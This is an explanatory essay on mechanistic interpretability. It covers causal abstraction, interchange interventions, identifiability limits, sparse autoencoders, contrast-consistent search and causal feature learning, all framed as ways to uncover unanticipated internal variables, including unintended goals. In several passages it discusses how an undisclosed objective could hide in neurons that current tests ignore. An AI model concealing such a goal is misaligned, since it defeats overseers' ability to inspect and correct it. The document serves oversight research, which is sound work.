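# Finding internal variables nobody thought to hypothesize in neural networks, including unexpected goals

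## What it means to find a variable without first guessing it

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the numbers used in that arithmetic, often billions, and no programmer writes down what each one is for. Interpretability is the study of what a trained network computes between input and output. Most interpretability tests begin with a guess. For example, a researcher might suspect that a language model keeps track of the subject of a sentence, and design a test for that. With a discovery method, the researcher instead runs an algorithm over the network's internal numbers and gets back a set of candidate variables. Some may represent things nobody would have thought to look for, such as a goal the developers never intended.

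### Activations, features and high-level variables

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, called activations, for each token, and each position in the list is a neuron. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network and can measure and alter its smallest parts with perfect precision, which nobody can do with the weather, a brain or an economy. But people can have a complete record of the arithmetic without knowing what it represents.

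Reading neurons one at a time does not help much, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a neuron sensitive to capitalized words, animal names and one-digit numbers. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across many neurons that a method proposes as units of meaning. The simplest pattern is a direction, a weighted sum of activations such as *d* = α*a*₁ + β*a*₂ + … The weights α and β are not stored anywhere in the network, so researchers have to find them among infinitely many possibilities.

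A high-level variable summarizes many smaller quantities, which affect later outcomes through it. In an example from *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024), a scientist studying how restaurant meals affect body mass replaces the grams of carbohydrate, fat and protein in a dish (*C*, *F* and *P*) with one number, calories, equal to 4*C* + 9*F* + 4*P*. This assumes that nine extra grams of carbohydrate and four extra grams of fat, which each add 36 calories, have the same effect on body mass. That causal claim can be false, in which case calories are the wrong summary. A claim that some group of neurons "stands for" a quantity can be wrong in the same way.

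### Checking a guess with a probe

Researchers often look for a chosen quantity with a probe, which is a small classifier. For example, to test whether a model represents the sentiment of a sentence, a researcher labels sentences as positive or negative, records the activations they produce, and trains the probe to predict the labels from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information about sentiment.

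Before a probe can be trained on labeled data, someone has to define the concept well enough to label the data. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) concludes that such probes can only find concepts researchers were already looking for. A probe also cannot show that the network uses the information the probe finds. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) presents a simple network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, plays no part in producing the output.

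### Checking a guess by intervention

To learn whether a network uses a value, a researcher has to change the value and observe the effect. Researchers usually reason about such changes with a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from its causes. An intervention replaces a rule, in the simplest case by setting a variable to a fixed value, and the remaining rules then determine the consequences. A neural network fits this description, with neurons as the variables and the trained weights as the rules, and so does a short algorithm that a person can read.

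Causal abstraction is the relation that holds when the readable model is a faithful summary of the network. It needs two translations, which Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, call the state map and the intervention map. The state map, τ, turns neuron values into values of the high-level variables. The intervention map, ω, turns a change to the neurons into the corresponding change to the high-level variables. Write *L* for the network and *H* for the high-level model. For every intervention *i* under consideration, the condition is

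τ(outcome of *L* under *i*) = outcome of *H* under ω(*i*).

In words, intervening on the network and then summarizing must give the same result as summarizing first and then intervening on the summary.

Suppose a researcher guesses that a network that adds three single-digit numbers *a*, *b* and *c* first computes *S* = *a* + *b*, stores *S* at some location in a middle layer, and then adds *c*. On the input (1, 2, 3), *S* would be 3 and the answer 6. On (4, 5, 6), *S* would be 9 and the answer 15. To test the guess, the researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6), replaces the activations at the suspected location with those from a run on (1, 2, 3), and lets the rest of the computation proceed. This is called an interchange intervention. If the guess is right, it sets *S* to 3, so the network should output 3 + 6 = 9 instead of 15.

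Other answers would be evidence against the guess. The result would be 1 + 5 + 6 = 12 if the location held only *a*, 6 if it already held the finished total, and still 15 if it played no part. A single 9 might be luck, so the researcher repeats the test on many pairs of inputs. With digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network and the high-level model give the same answer.

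Geiger and colleagues introduced their version of this method in 2021, using an adding network of the same kind. It has three stages: write down a causal model that might explain the behaviour, search for places in the network that might hold its variables, and test each place by interchange. They then tried a harder task, deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. An algorithm with a known tree structure had generated the sentences, so that tree was a natural hypothesis. A network based on the language model BERT scored 88% on the task, and an LSTM, an older type of network, scored 46%. For each variable in the tree, they ran interventions on all one million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples, then looked for the largest group of examples in which every pair behaved as predicted. For almost every variable, that group was a significant part of the sample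 for BERT and much smaller for the LSTM. The match was therefore only partial, but it was enough to distinguish BERT from the LSTM, which had not learned the task.

The same study checked its guess with both probes and interventions. Probes found the relation between the two sentences' object phrases at nearly every location tested, but changing the activations changed the answer in the predicted way at only a few. Hypothesis testing is useful because it turns an interpretation into a claim that an experiment can refute, and it rules out many claims that probing alone would support.

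### What a passed test leaves open

The adding network might also have a second internal variable that determines whether it writes "9" or "nine". The researcher hasn't thought of this variable, and the high-level model, which outputs only a number, doesn't include it. The state map sends both "9" and "nine" to the number nine, so all million pairs agree and the guess about *S* scores 100%, but the researcher learns nothing about the second variable. Scoring the exact text might not help either. If every test prompt called for digits, the second variable would never change and the score would still be perfect.

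The formal definition in Geiger and colleagues' 2023 account allows for a leftover set of neurons that correspond to nothing in the high-level model. Ignoring some neurons is a legitimate way to simplify a network, as are merging several variables into one and merging several values into one. But the leftover set can contain anything, including an undisclosed objective. The score is also a fairly narrow check on the variables the researcher did include. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, observe that it depends only on the high-level model's answer under an intervention, not on that model's variables or causal graph.

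A guess can also be nearly right. Mueller and colleagues describe a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first thought it represented each square as black or white, but later work found that it represented "my pieces" and "opponent's pieces", so the coding flips with every turn. Sharkey and colleagues describe a stranger case, a small network that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face). It used a Fourier transform, which researchers understood only in retrospect, whereas a person might have expected it to carry digits.

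For some systems there is no sensible guess to start from. As Saulus and colleagues put it, people can propose a procedure for two-digit addition because they know how to add, but nobody can propose one for a network that predicts how proteins fold. Guess-and-check is still the standard practice. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), for example, describes causal abstraction of a language model as hypothesizing a higher-level model and then verifying it.

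### What a discovery method has to do

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into decomposition, description and validation. A search for unforeseen variables also requires recognizing which ones matter. The digit-or-word variable illustrates each step.

The first step is to generate a candidate variable. An algorithm given activations from thousands of unlabelled runs might find a direction along which every activation has one of two values. At this point, the candidate is a list of weights that nobody has interpreted.

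A person or another model then has to name the candidate variable, usually by collecting the inputs on which it is most active and looking for what they share, which in this example is spelled-out answers. People see common features too easily. In a study of BERT that Sharkey and colleagues cite, annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. The method also often yields plausible descriptions for arbitrary directions.

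Next comes the causal test. Unsupervised searches mostly pick up correlations, so the researcher has to force the candidate to its other value and check that "9" becomes "nine". Mueller and colleagues define the size of such a change as the indirect effect:

IE = *m*(*x* | *z* = *z*₁) − *m*(*x* | do(*z* = *z*₂))

Here *x* is the input, *z* is the candidate variable, *z*₁ is its natural value, *z*₂ is the value the researcher forces on it, and *m* is some measure of the output. If *m* is the probability of writing a digit, and the intervention lowers it from 0.95 to 0.05, the effect is 0.90. If *m* is the probability of giving the right number, whether as a digit or a word, the effect is zero and the variable appears to do nothing. So even when an algorithm proposes the right candidate, the researcher can discard it because they measured the wrong property of the output.

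Last, the variable has to stand out from the rest. Researchers built a sparse dictionary (a learned list of features) for GPT-4 that had 16 million entries. That is too many descriptions for people to read, so researchers have to filter them, and the filter reflects someone's idea of what would be important. Published methods often cover only some of these steps. For instance, *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) concentrates on decomposition and leaves description and validation for separate treatment.

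### How unsupervised is unsupervised?

*Position* (2025), a paper defending sparse autoencoders (networks trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a learned dictionary), makes a useful distinction between tasks where the method takes a known concept as input and discovery, where the concept is an output. The distinction is less sharp in practice, because a method that needs no concept as input still needs other things from its user.

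Some methods loosen the requirement to guess the variable first but don't remove it. Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. It uses no truth labels, relying instead on the rule that a statement and its negation should have consistent probabilities, but it still needs a dataset with clear positive and negative cases. Muratore and Mathis drop the executable algorithm that interchange tests normally require. For a four-option question, their user still has to choose the position of the answer as the variable, list the four answer labels, and state that an intervention should carry the chosen position over from one prompt to another. The method takes everything else from the model, including its wrong answers. On a standard benchmark, it performed on par with a fully supervised method given the same data and training budget.

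An exhaustive search requires no theory of how the network does the task. The researcher alters each neuron in turn and records which ones change the output. The researcher still makes assumptions in choosing which behaviour to measure and in treating individual neurons as the units. Because of the second choice, the search can't find a variable that exists only as a pattern across several neurons.

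A sparse autoencoder doesn't need its user to specify a concept or behaviour in advance. But it assumes that features are directions and that few are active at once, and the user still chooses the dictionary size and the training text. The choice of text can determine which features the autoencoder finds. Sharkey and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on pretraining text generally lacked good features for refusing a harmful request, while those trained on chat-formatted text had them. A researcher who knew nothing about refusal and trained only on pretraining text could easily have missed it.

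Saulus and colleagues propose a method that learns the high-level causal model itself from low-level measurements. The method assumes that a small number of hidden factors carry the influence of some neurons on others. They say they need an assumption of this kind because an unsupervised objective usually has many equivalent solutions, and the data alone can't determine which one to choose.

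## Why activations alone do not determine the variables

An algorithm can reproduce a network's activations perfectly and still return the wrong variables, because many sets of variables could have produced the same activations. The variables are identifiable if the data and the assumptions leave only one answer, apart from differences that researchers consider harmless. Theorems vary in how many of these differences they allow.

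### Grades of identifiability

In the adding network from earlier, let *z*₁ be the total and *z*₂ the format of the answer, 1 for words and 0 for digits. A discovery method is given neither variable and returns two numbers of its own for each input.

The strongest guarantee in common use is identifiability up to order and scale. A method with this guarantee might return −3*z*₂ first and 2*z*₁ second, which is harmless because each number still tracks exactly one variable. A slightly weaker guarantee also allows the method to apply any one-to-one function to each variable separately, such as returning *z*₁³ in place of *z*₁. Assuming that the variables are independent can't rule this out because, as *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) explains, if two variables are independent, any function of the first is also independent of any function of the second.

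Identifiability up to an affine map is weaker still, because the method may return weighted sums plus constants, such as *z*₁ + *z*₂ and *z*₁ − *z*₂ + 5. A linear probe on these numbers can still detect whether the network will spell out its answer, but a researcher who changes the first number and holds the second fixed will change both the total and the format. In the weakest case, the method may return any one-to-one function of the whole set of variables. This preserves all the information, but no single number has to mean anything, and the raw activations may already meet this standard.

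Extra assumptions can give a method a stronger recovery guarantee. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues first prove that the variables can be recovered up to an affine map. They then add the condition that changing one variable is enough to change some behaviours, and prove recovery up to order and scale.

### Rotating two variables

Let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be independent, each with a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Now define two new variables:

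*y*₁ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and *y*₂ = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2

This turns the axes by 45 degrees and flips one of them. Each new variable has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. The probability density of the original pair depends only on *z*₁² + *z*₂², which equals *y*₁² + *y*₂². So the new pair has the same distribution as the old one, and no statistic can distinguish them, however much data there is. The same is true for every other angle, so there are infinitely many equally good answers.

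Suppose instead that each variable is a fair coin toss worth +1 or −1. After the turn, the four possible points are (√2, 0), (0, √2), (0, −√2) and (−√2, 0). Whenever *y*₁ is nonzero, *y*₂ is zero, so the new variables are not independent and a method that looks for independence can reject them. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) restates a theorem by Pierre Comon that two weighted sums of independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that contributes to both is Gaussian. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this fact to recover the variables, up to order and scale, when the mixing is linear and at most one variable is Gaussian.

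Sparsity can also help select between the original variables and the mixture. If only one variable is active at a time, typical data points are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the absolute values of each point's coordinates add up to 1. After the turn, the points are about (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and the sum is about 1.41. A method that minimizes this sum would therefore select the original variables. But if the two variables were always active together, the typical point would be (1, 1), which the turn would move to about (1.41, 0). The sum would fall from 2 to about 1.41, so the same method would select the mixture.

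### Nonlinear mixing

When variables are mixed nonlinearly, knowing that they are independent is not enough to identify them, even if they are non-Gaussian. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that infinitely many transformations turn the data into independent variables unless one assumes more structure, according to *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026).

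For example, suppose we replace each person's height in a large population with its percentile, and each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. The two percentiles are independent, although height and weight are not, and together they preserve all the original information. Starting with weight instead gives a different independent pair. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* points out that independent components of this kind are generally still mixtures of the true variables.

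Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a related result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). A representation is disentangled if each of its numbers tracks one underlying factor. Suppose independent factors generate the data. Some function can turn them into a second set of factors with the same distribution, such that changing any one factor in the first set changes every factor in the second. Either set could have generated the same data. A representation that disentangles one set must mix up the other, and no method can identify the real set from the data alone. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that this holds even with infinite data.

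The theorem formally covers only independent factors, although *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) predicts a similar result for dependent ones. It also concerns arbitrary sources of data, whereas real data may have structure that leads a particular model to the right solution. So unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee in general that a method finds the right variables, but a given method may still succeed on a given network.

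### What restores uniqueness, and whether an interpreter has it

Researchers in causal representation learning try to recover causal variables from raw measurements and to prove when this is possible. Their theorems add information or assumptions until only one answer is left. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) groups these additions into interventions, natural variation across environments or over time, and restrictions on the model, such as sparsity. Most theorems combine several of them.

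Interventional data looks like the easiest kind to get, since a researcher can edit any activation in a network and measure the effect. This matters because observations are generally not enough to answer questions about interventions without further assumptions, a known result that *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) restates.

However, the theorems usually require interventions on the underlying variables, and researchers can only edit neurons. To change the total without changing the format, they have to know which edit does that, which is what they are trying to find out. The summary may also be badly chosen, as with the calorie count, and then an intervention on it has no single effect. In Xia and Bareinboim's example, raising "total cholesterol" is ambiguous because HDL cholesterol lowers the rate of heart disease and LDL cholesterol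 raises it. Joshi and colleagues also warn that an edit can alter how the rest of the network processes a variable, so the result may reflect how the researcher made the edit.

A researcher can also create several environments by running a language model on different mixtures of languages, topics and formats. But the variables have to vary separately. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. In theory, the method recovers the concepts that vary, up to order and scale. If sentiment and topic always change together, though, it can't separate them.

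Sparsity is an assumption about the network that may be false, but where it holds, it can greatly help to identify the variables. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) uses it to prove one of the first identifiability results for nonlinear mixing without labels or other side information. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that features can be identifiable even when their number is unknown and exceeds the number of neurons, if each data point contains only a few of them and some further conditions hold. Classical theory also requires the feature directions to be close to perpendicular. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) considers this unlikely in large language models and describes identifiability as a persistent problem for sparse autoencoders, which can yield different concepts when trained twice on the same data. Researchers can fine-tune a model to make its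 features closer to perpendicular, which improves identifiability, but they are then interpreting an altered model. Saulus and colleagues rely on a different structural assumption, the anchor condition.

Non-Gaussianity is often present and easy to check, but Comon's theorem also assumes linear mixing and independent variables. In text, topic, tone and language tend to be correlated, so independence is doubtful.

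### Counting explanations of small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether more than one explanation of a network can pass the field's usual tests. They trained networks small enough for a computer to list every explanation of certain kinds.

Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR, and they can use different internal variables. A network could compute whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then output 1 if only the former is true. It could also compute whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then output 1 if either is true.

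The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85 perfect ones. For each circuit, they listed the consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates, and found 535.8 on average, or about 45,500 in all. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that passed every interchange intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm. They therefore could not tell from a score of 100% which algorithm the network used or where its variables were.

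The researchers repeated the exercise on larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match to an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding functions beyond about four did not reduce it further. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the set to one either.

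It is hard to know how far these counts carry over to language models. XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from random noise that the researchers added, so there are few inputs on which competing explanations could differ. A language model has far more varied inputs, and each extra input could rule out some candidate explanations, but a bigger network also has more candidates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

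### When the map from neurons to variables is unrestricted

Méloux and colleagues considered only fairly simple ways of reading variables from neurons. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when the method can be arbitrarily complex. They use the term "alignment map" for the function that converts activations into candidate variables and back.

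They proved that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task will pass every interchange test on any network that performs the task. The assumptions are:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
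- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these are reasonable for practical networks, though they acknowledge exceptions.

The alignment map can act roughly like a lookup table. Each input produces a distinct pattern of activations, so the map can recover the input, compute the algorithm's variables and put them in separate slots. After the researcher swaps the contents of a slot, the map converts the result into activations that produce the answer the algorithm predicts. The map itself then implements the algorithm, and the network need not have used those variables.

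To find out whether such maps can be learned in practice, Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as alignment maps. In one task, the model had to complete sentences such as "Ana and Tom met at the station, and Tom gave a ticket to" with the right name. The candidate algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order in which the names recurred. They tested this algorithm on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

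The researchers could align the algorithm with models of every size, although only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task. They even reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights. In the largest model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, including before the model began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear maps scored almost perfectly only in the fully trained model.

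In a second task, the network had to decide whether two pairs of vectors were alike, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. With linear maps, the scores for two of the candidate algorithms fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network kept its variables in an accessible form. The drop disappeared with nonlinear maps, and the most complex maps scored over 80% even on untrained networks.

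Testing on new cases can expose at least some maps that have memorized their answers. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, it scored poorly. But they also found maps that scored well on ordinary test data held out from training, so success on such data does not prove that the network uses the variable.

Researchers who allow only linear maps can miss variables that the network stores nonlinearly, but if they allow any map, they can find almost any variable in almost any network. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a restriction between these extremes. All of these tests used interventions, so even the ability to edit activations does not determine the variables without some restriction on the map.

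### Contrast-consistent search

Another approach is to specify a property that the desired variable should have, as contrast-consistent search does. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced this method, the label-free search for truth mentioned earlier, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022).

The method turns each question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and records the model's activations on both. It normalizes the two groups separately to remove the difference between the two words. A probe then gives each text a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No", and training minimizes

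[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proves that many features besides knowledge meet this objective. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe can output *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it does not. Both terms are then zero for every question, so the probe gets the best possible score but gives no information about truth. The proof establishes only that such probes exist. Training might never find them, and a linear probe might be unable to express them.

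Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what the method finds in practice. In one experiment, they asked the language model Chinchilla to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. They trained 50 probes that differed only in their random starting values. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many identified the added word with 100% accuracy. When a more realistic prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Two standard techniques that do not use the consistency rule, principal component analysis and clustering, also picked up the distractions.

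This suggests that the method worked in earlier tests largely because truth happened to be prominent in them. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the implicit assumption that knowledge is the most salient feature left once normalization has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No".

The probes in the Alice experiment found Alice's opinion, which was a prominent feature of the activations. That counts as a finding for someone looking for unanticipated variables, but it would be a mistake to call it the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have the same trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it simulates believes. Goals raise a similar difficulty, since several goals can fit the same behaviour.

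### How much uniqueness does an interpreter need?

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should use causal inference to decide which claims an interpretability result can support. They rely on a hierarchy of questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which each question needs stronger evidence than the one before it. For refusal, a researcher might ask whether some activations predict that a model will refuse a request, whether editing them changes how often it refuses, or whether a particular edit would have made it refuse a specific request that it granted. Even the right type of evidence may fit several answers, so Joshi and colleagues also want researchers to state which alternatives their data cannot exclude. For instance, a sparse autoencoder that rebuilds activations accurately shows that one set of features works, but other sets might work equally well.

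Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording could suggest more than the method had established. Typically, a paper uses a probe to predict a property and then states that the model "encodes" it. The figure is rough because a language model did the initial coding, agreement among the seven models that repeated it was moderate, and the scheme treated hedged claims as unhedged. The share fell to 47% under a more lenient treatment of conventional phrases. Joshi and colleagues stress that the study measured how readers might take the wording, not whether the findings were correct.

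A pragmatist can reply that uniqueness may not matter much. If every surviving explanation predicts the effects of interventions equally well, a researcher can use whichever is most convenient. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, and mention that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. The rotation example also gives the view some support, because someone who knows *y*₁ and *y*₂ can calculate the result of any change to *z*₁ or *z*₂ by converting between the two pairs.

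Joshi and colleagues accept part of this. They regard two representations as equivalent in practice if they behave identically under every available interaction, and they think different tasks need different degrees of identifiability. For example, sorting inputs into two classes requires identifying the representation only up to an affine transformation, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual variable.

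They object that researchers test an explanation on some prompts and edits and then rely on it elsewhere. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone paraphrases the question, and probes on sparse autoencoder features that fail on new kinds of data. Explanations that predicted the same results in every test may predict different results in such cases. For instance, explanations of the adding network with and without the format variable predict the same results until a prompt asks for the answer in words.

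## Learning a high-level causal model from neuron measurements

A researcher who cannot guess a system's high-level variables can use an algorithm to define them by their effects. For example, a neuroscientist may want to know which features of a picture drive a group of neurons. Neuroscientists would usually prepare pictures that each represent a hypothesis, such as whole faces, eyes or mouths, and compare the responses. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, point out that the hypotheses may be wrong or may not match the features that matter. They propose an approach known as causal feature learning, which involves showing a broad range of pictures and deriving the categories from the neurons' responses.

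### Grouping states that have the same effect

In causal feature learning, two pictures belong to the same group if they have the same effect. Write man(*i*) for an experiment in which the researcher sets the picture to *i*, and *j* for a detailed record of the neurons' response. Pictures *i*₁ and *i*₂ are in the same group if, for every possible response *j*,

P(*j* | man(*i*₁)) = P(*j* | man(*i*₂)).

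Likewise, two responses are in the same group if each picture makes one exactly as likely as the other. The groups of pictures are the values of a high-level cause variable, and the groups of responses are the values of a high-level effect variable. Chalupka and colleagues prove that any coarser grouping loses some information about how pictures affect responses.

They tested the idea on 100 simulated neurons. A horizontal bar in the picture makes half of the neurons fire together in a single pulse, with probability 0.8. A vertical bar makes the same half fire in a 30 Hz rhythm, also with probability 0.8. A picture with both bars therefore produces both patterns 64% of the time and neither 4% of the time. The position of the bars makes no difference, so thousands of pictures fall into four groups: horizontal bar only, vertical bar only, both and neither. The other half of the neurons do not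 respond to the picture, but they fire in a rhythm of their own half the time.

The algorithm received 10,000 pictures with one response to each, and no information about bars, pulses or rhythms. It estimated how likely each response was after each picture, and put the estimates in a table with a row per picture and a column per response. It then clustered similar rows and similar columns, and merged picture clusters with nearly the same effects and response clusters with nearly the same causes. This produced the four correct groups of pictures and the four correct groups of responses. Clustering the responses directly would have split each true group in two, because the rhythm in the unrelated neurons is conspicuous. Contrast-consistent search failed in much the same way when its probes detected the random words "Banana" and "Shed".

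A four-valued variable is less useful than two separate ones, so Chalupka and colleagues give a procedure for splitting it. "Horizontal bar" counts as a cause of the pulse because the probability of a pulse is 0.8 with the bar and 0 without it, whatever else is in the picture. "Vertical bar" does not count, because the probability with a vertical bar is 0 or 0.8 depending on whether there is also a horizontal bar. The same ambiguity makes total cholesterol a bad variable. The procedure tries every way of merging the groups and keeps those with unambiguous effects. Almost all possible systems have no such split, so finding one is strong evidence of separate mechanisms.

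*Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to real measurements of wind and sea surface temperature along the equatorial Pacific. The algorithm learned variables whose values included El Niño and La Niña, two unusual climate states, without information about when either had occurred. Clustering the temperatures alone did not find El Niño, nor did clustering wind and temperature together. So the method can find a variable that scientists consider real without anyone specifying it in advance.

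That analysis used passive observations, which may reflect a common cause of the wind and the temperature. Chalupka and colleagues prove that grouping by observation almost never puts together states that have different effects, though it may separate states that have the same effect. A scientist can therefore run one experiment per observational group and merge the groups that have the same effect, but nobody can run such experiments on the Pacific. Höltgen (2021), in *Encoding Causal Macrovariables*, adds that the method assumes the direction of causation is known and produces only categories, which carry less information than continuous variables. His alternative trains one neural network to compress one dataset into a few numbers that predict the other, and a second network to do the reverse. On climate data, it found two continuous variables that match the two known types of El Niño.

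In an artificial neural network, researchers know the direction of causation and can run as many experiments as they like. But causal feature learning describes a single link from one set of measurements to another, whereas a network computes in many steps. Also, two prompts rarely give a language model exactly the same probabilities for the next word, so applying its grouping rule strictly would put nearly every prompt in its own group.

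### Methods that need some high-level information

Later researchers tried to learn the whole causal abstraction, with several high-level variables and the rules that connect them. Most of their methods need information that someone looking for an unforeseen variable would not have. Massidda, Magliacane and Bacciu (2024), in *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models*, learn the summary and both causal models from data, but they need a small extra dataset that records the low-level and high-level variables together. Collecting it requires already being able to measure the high-level variables. *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) also requires information from both levels. Xia and Bareinboim work from low-level data, but their basic method requires the user to specify which measurements belong together, as when an economist combines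 consumption, investment, government spending and trade into gross domestic product.

Targeted reduction, a method that Armin Kekić and colleagues published in 2024, uses interventions on the low-level system to build a simpler causal model of what affects one chosen quantity. It could reveal unexpected causes of a behaviour a researcher has already decided to study, but it is not a general search for the system's variables.

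*Unsupervised Causal Abstraction* (Yuchen Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses no high-level information. The paper finds that many abstractions are usually consistent with the same system without this information, so its method prefers the one that captures the most variation in the low-level measurements. This preference could cause a search for hidden goals to miss one that influences the activations only occasionally, because such a goal would account for little of their variation.

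Both linear approaches are also limited because each low-level variable can belong to only one high-level variable. Massidda and colleagues prove that this restriction is unavoidable if the models and the summary are linear and the summary has to stay consistent under every possible intervention. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things do not fit this restriction.

### Neurons linked through a few factors

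Saulus and colleagues allow the groups to overlap. In their model, neurons influence one another only through a few hidden factors. A factor's parents are the neurons that determine its value, and its children are the neurons whose values depend on it. Romain Lopez and colleagues introduced such factor graphs in 2022 to learn which low-level variables affect which others. Saulus and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the factors are also the variables of a valid high-level causal model.

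Consider six neurons and two factors. Factor *Z*₁ has parents *X*₁ and *X*₂ and children *X*₄ and *X*₅. Factor *Z*₂ has parents *X*₂ and *X*₃ and children *X*₅ and *X*₆. An experimenter who could measure only the neurons would find these effects, where 1 means that the neuron on the left affects the neuron at the top:

| | *X*₄ | *X*₅ | *X*₆ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X*₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *X*₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
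| *X*₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The full table for all six neurons is the adjacency matrix, *A*, and its remaining entries are all 0. Two smaller tables contain the same information. *Q* records which neurons are parents of each factor, and *R* records which neurons are its children. *A* is the Boolean product of *Q* and the transpose of *R*, so the entry for *X*ᵢ and *X*ⱼ is 1 if at least one factor has *X*ᵢ as a parent and *X*ⱼ as a child. *X*₂ affects *X*₅ through both factors, so ordinary matrix multiplication would give 2 for that entry, but the Boolean product gives 1. The reduction in entries grows with the size of the system. For 96 neurons and three factors, *A* has 9,216 entries, while *Q* and *R* together have 576.

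### The factors form a causal abstraction

Theorem 1 of Saulus and colleagues applies when the factor graph is already known. To see how it works, give the example some rules and add a third factor:

*Z*₁ = *X*₁ + *X*₂ and *Z*₂ = *X*₂ + *X*₃

*X*₄ = 2*Z*₁ and *X*₆ = *Z*₂

*Z*₃ = *X*₄ + *X*₆

Substituting the rules for *X*₄ and *X*₆ into the last line removes the neurons and leaves a high-level rule, *Z*₃ = 2*Z*₁ + *Z*₂. If the first three neurons have the values 1, 2 and 3, then *Z*₁ is 3, *Z*₂ is 5 and *Z*₃ is 11.

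Now suppose a researcher forces *X*₄ to 0. In the network, *Z*₃ becomes 0 + 5 = 5. In the high-level model, the same intervention replaces the term 2*Z*₁ with 0, so the rule becomes *Z*₃ = 0 + *Z*₂, which also gives 5. Theorem 1 shows that the two calculations agree for any set of neurons the researcher fixes and any random influences on them, provided the graph has no loops and the factors have no random influences of their own.

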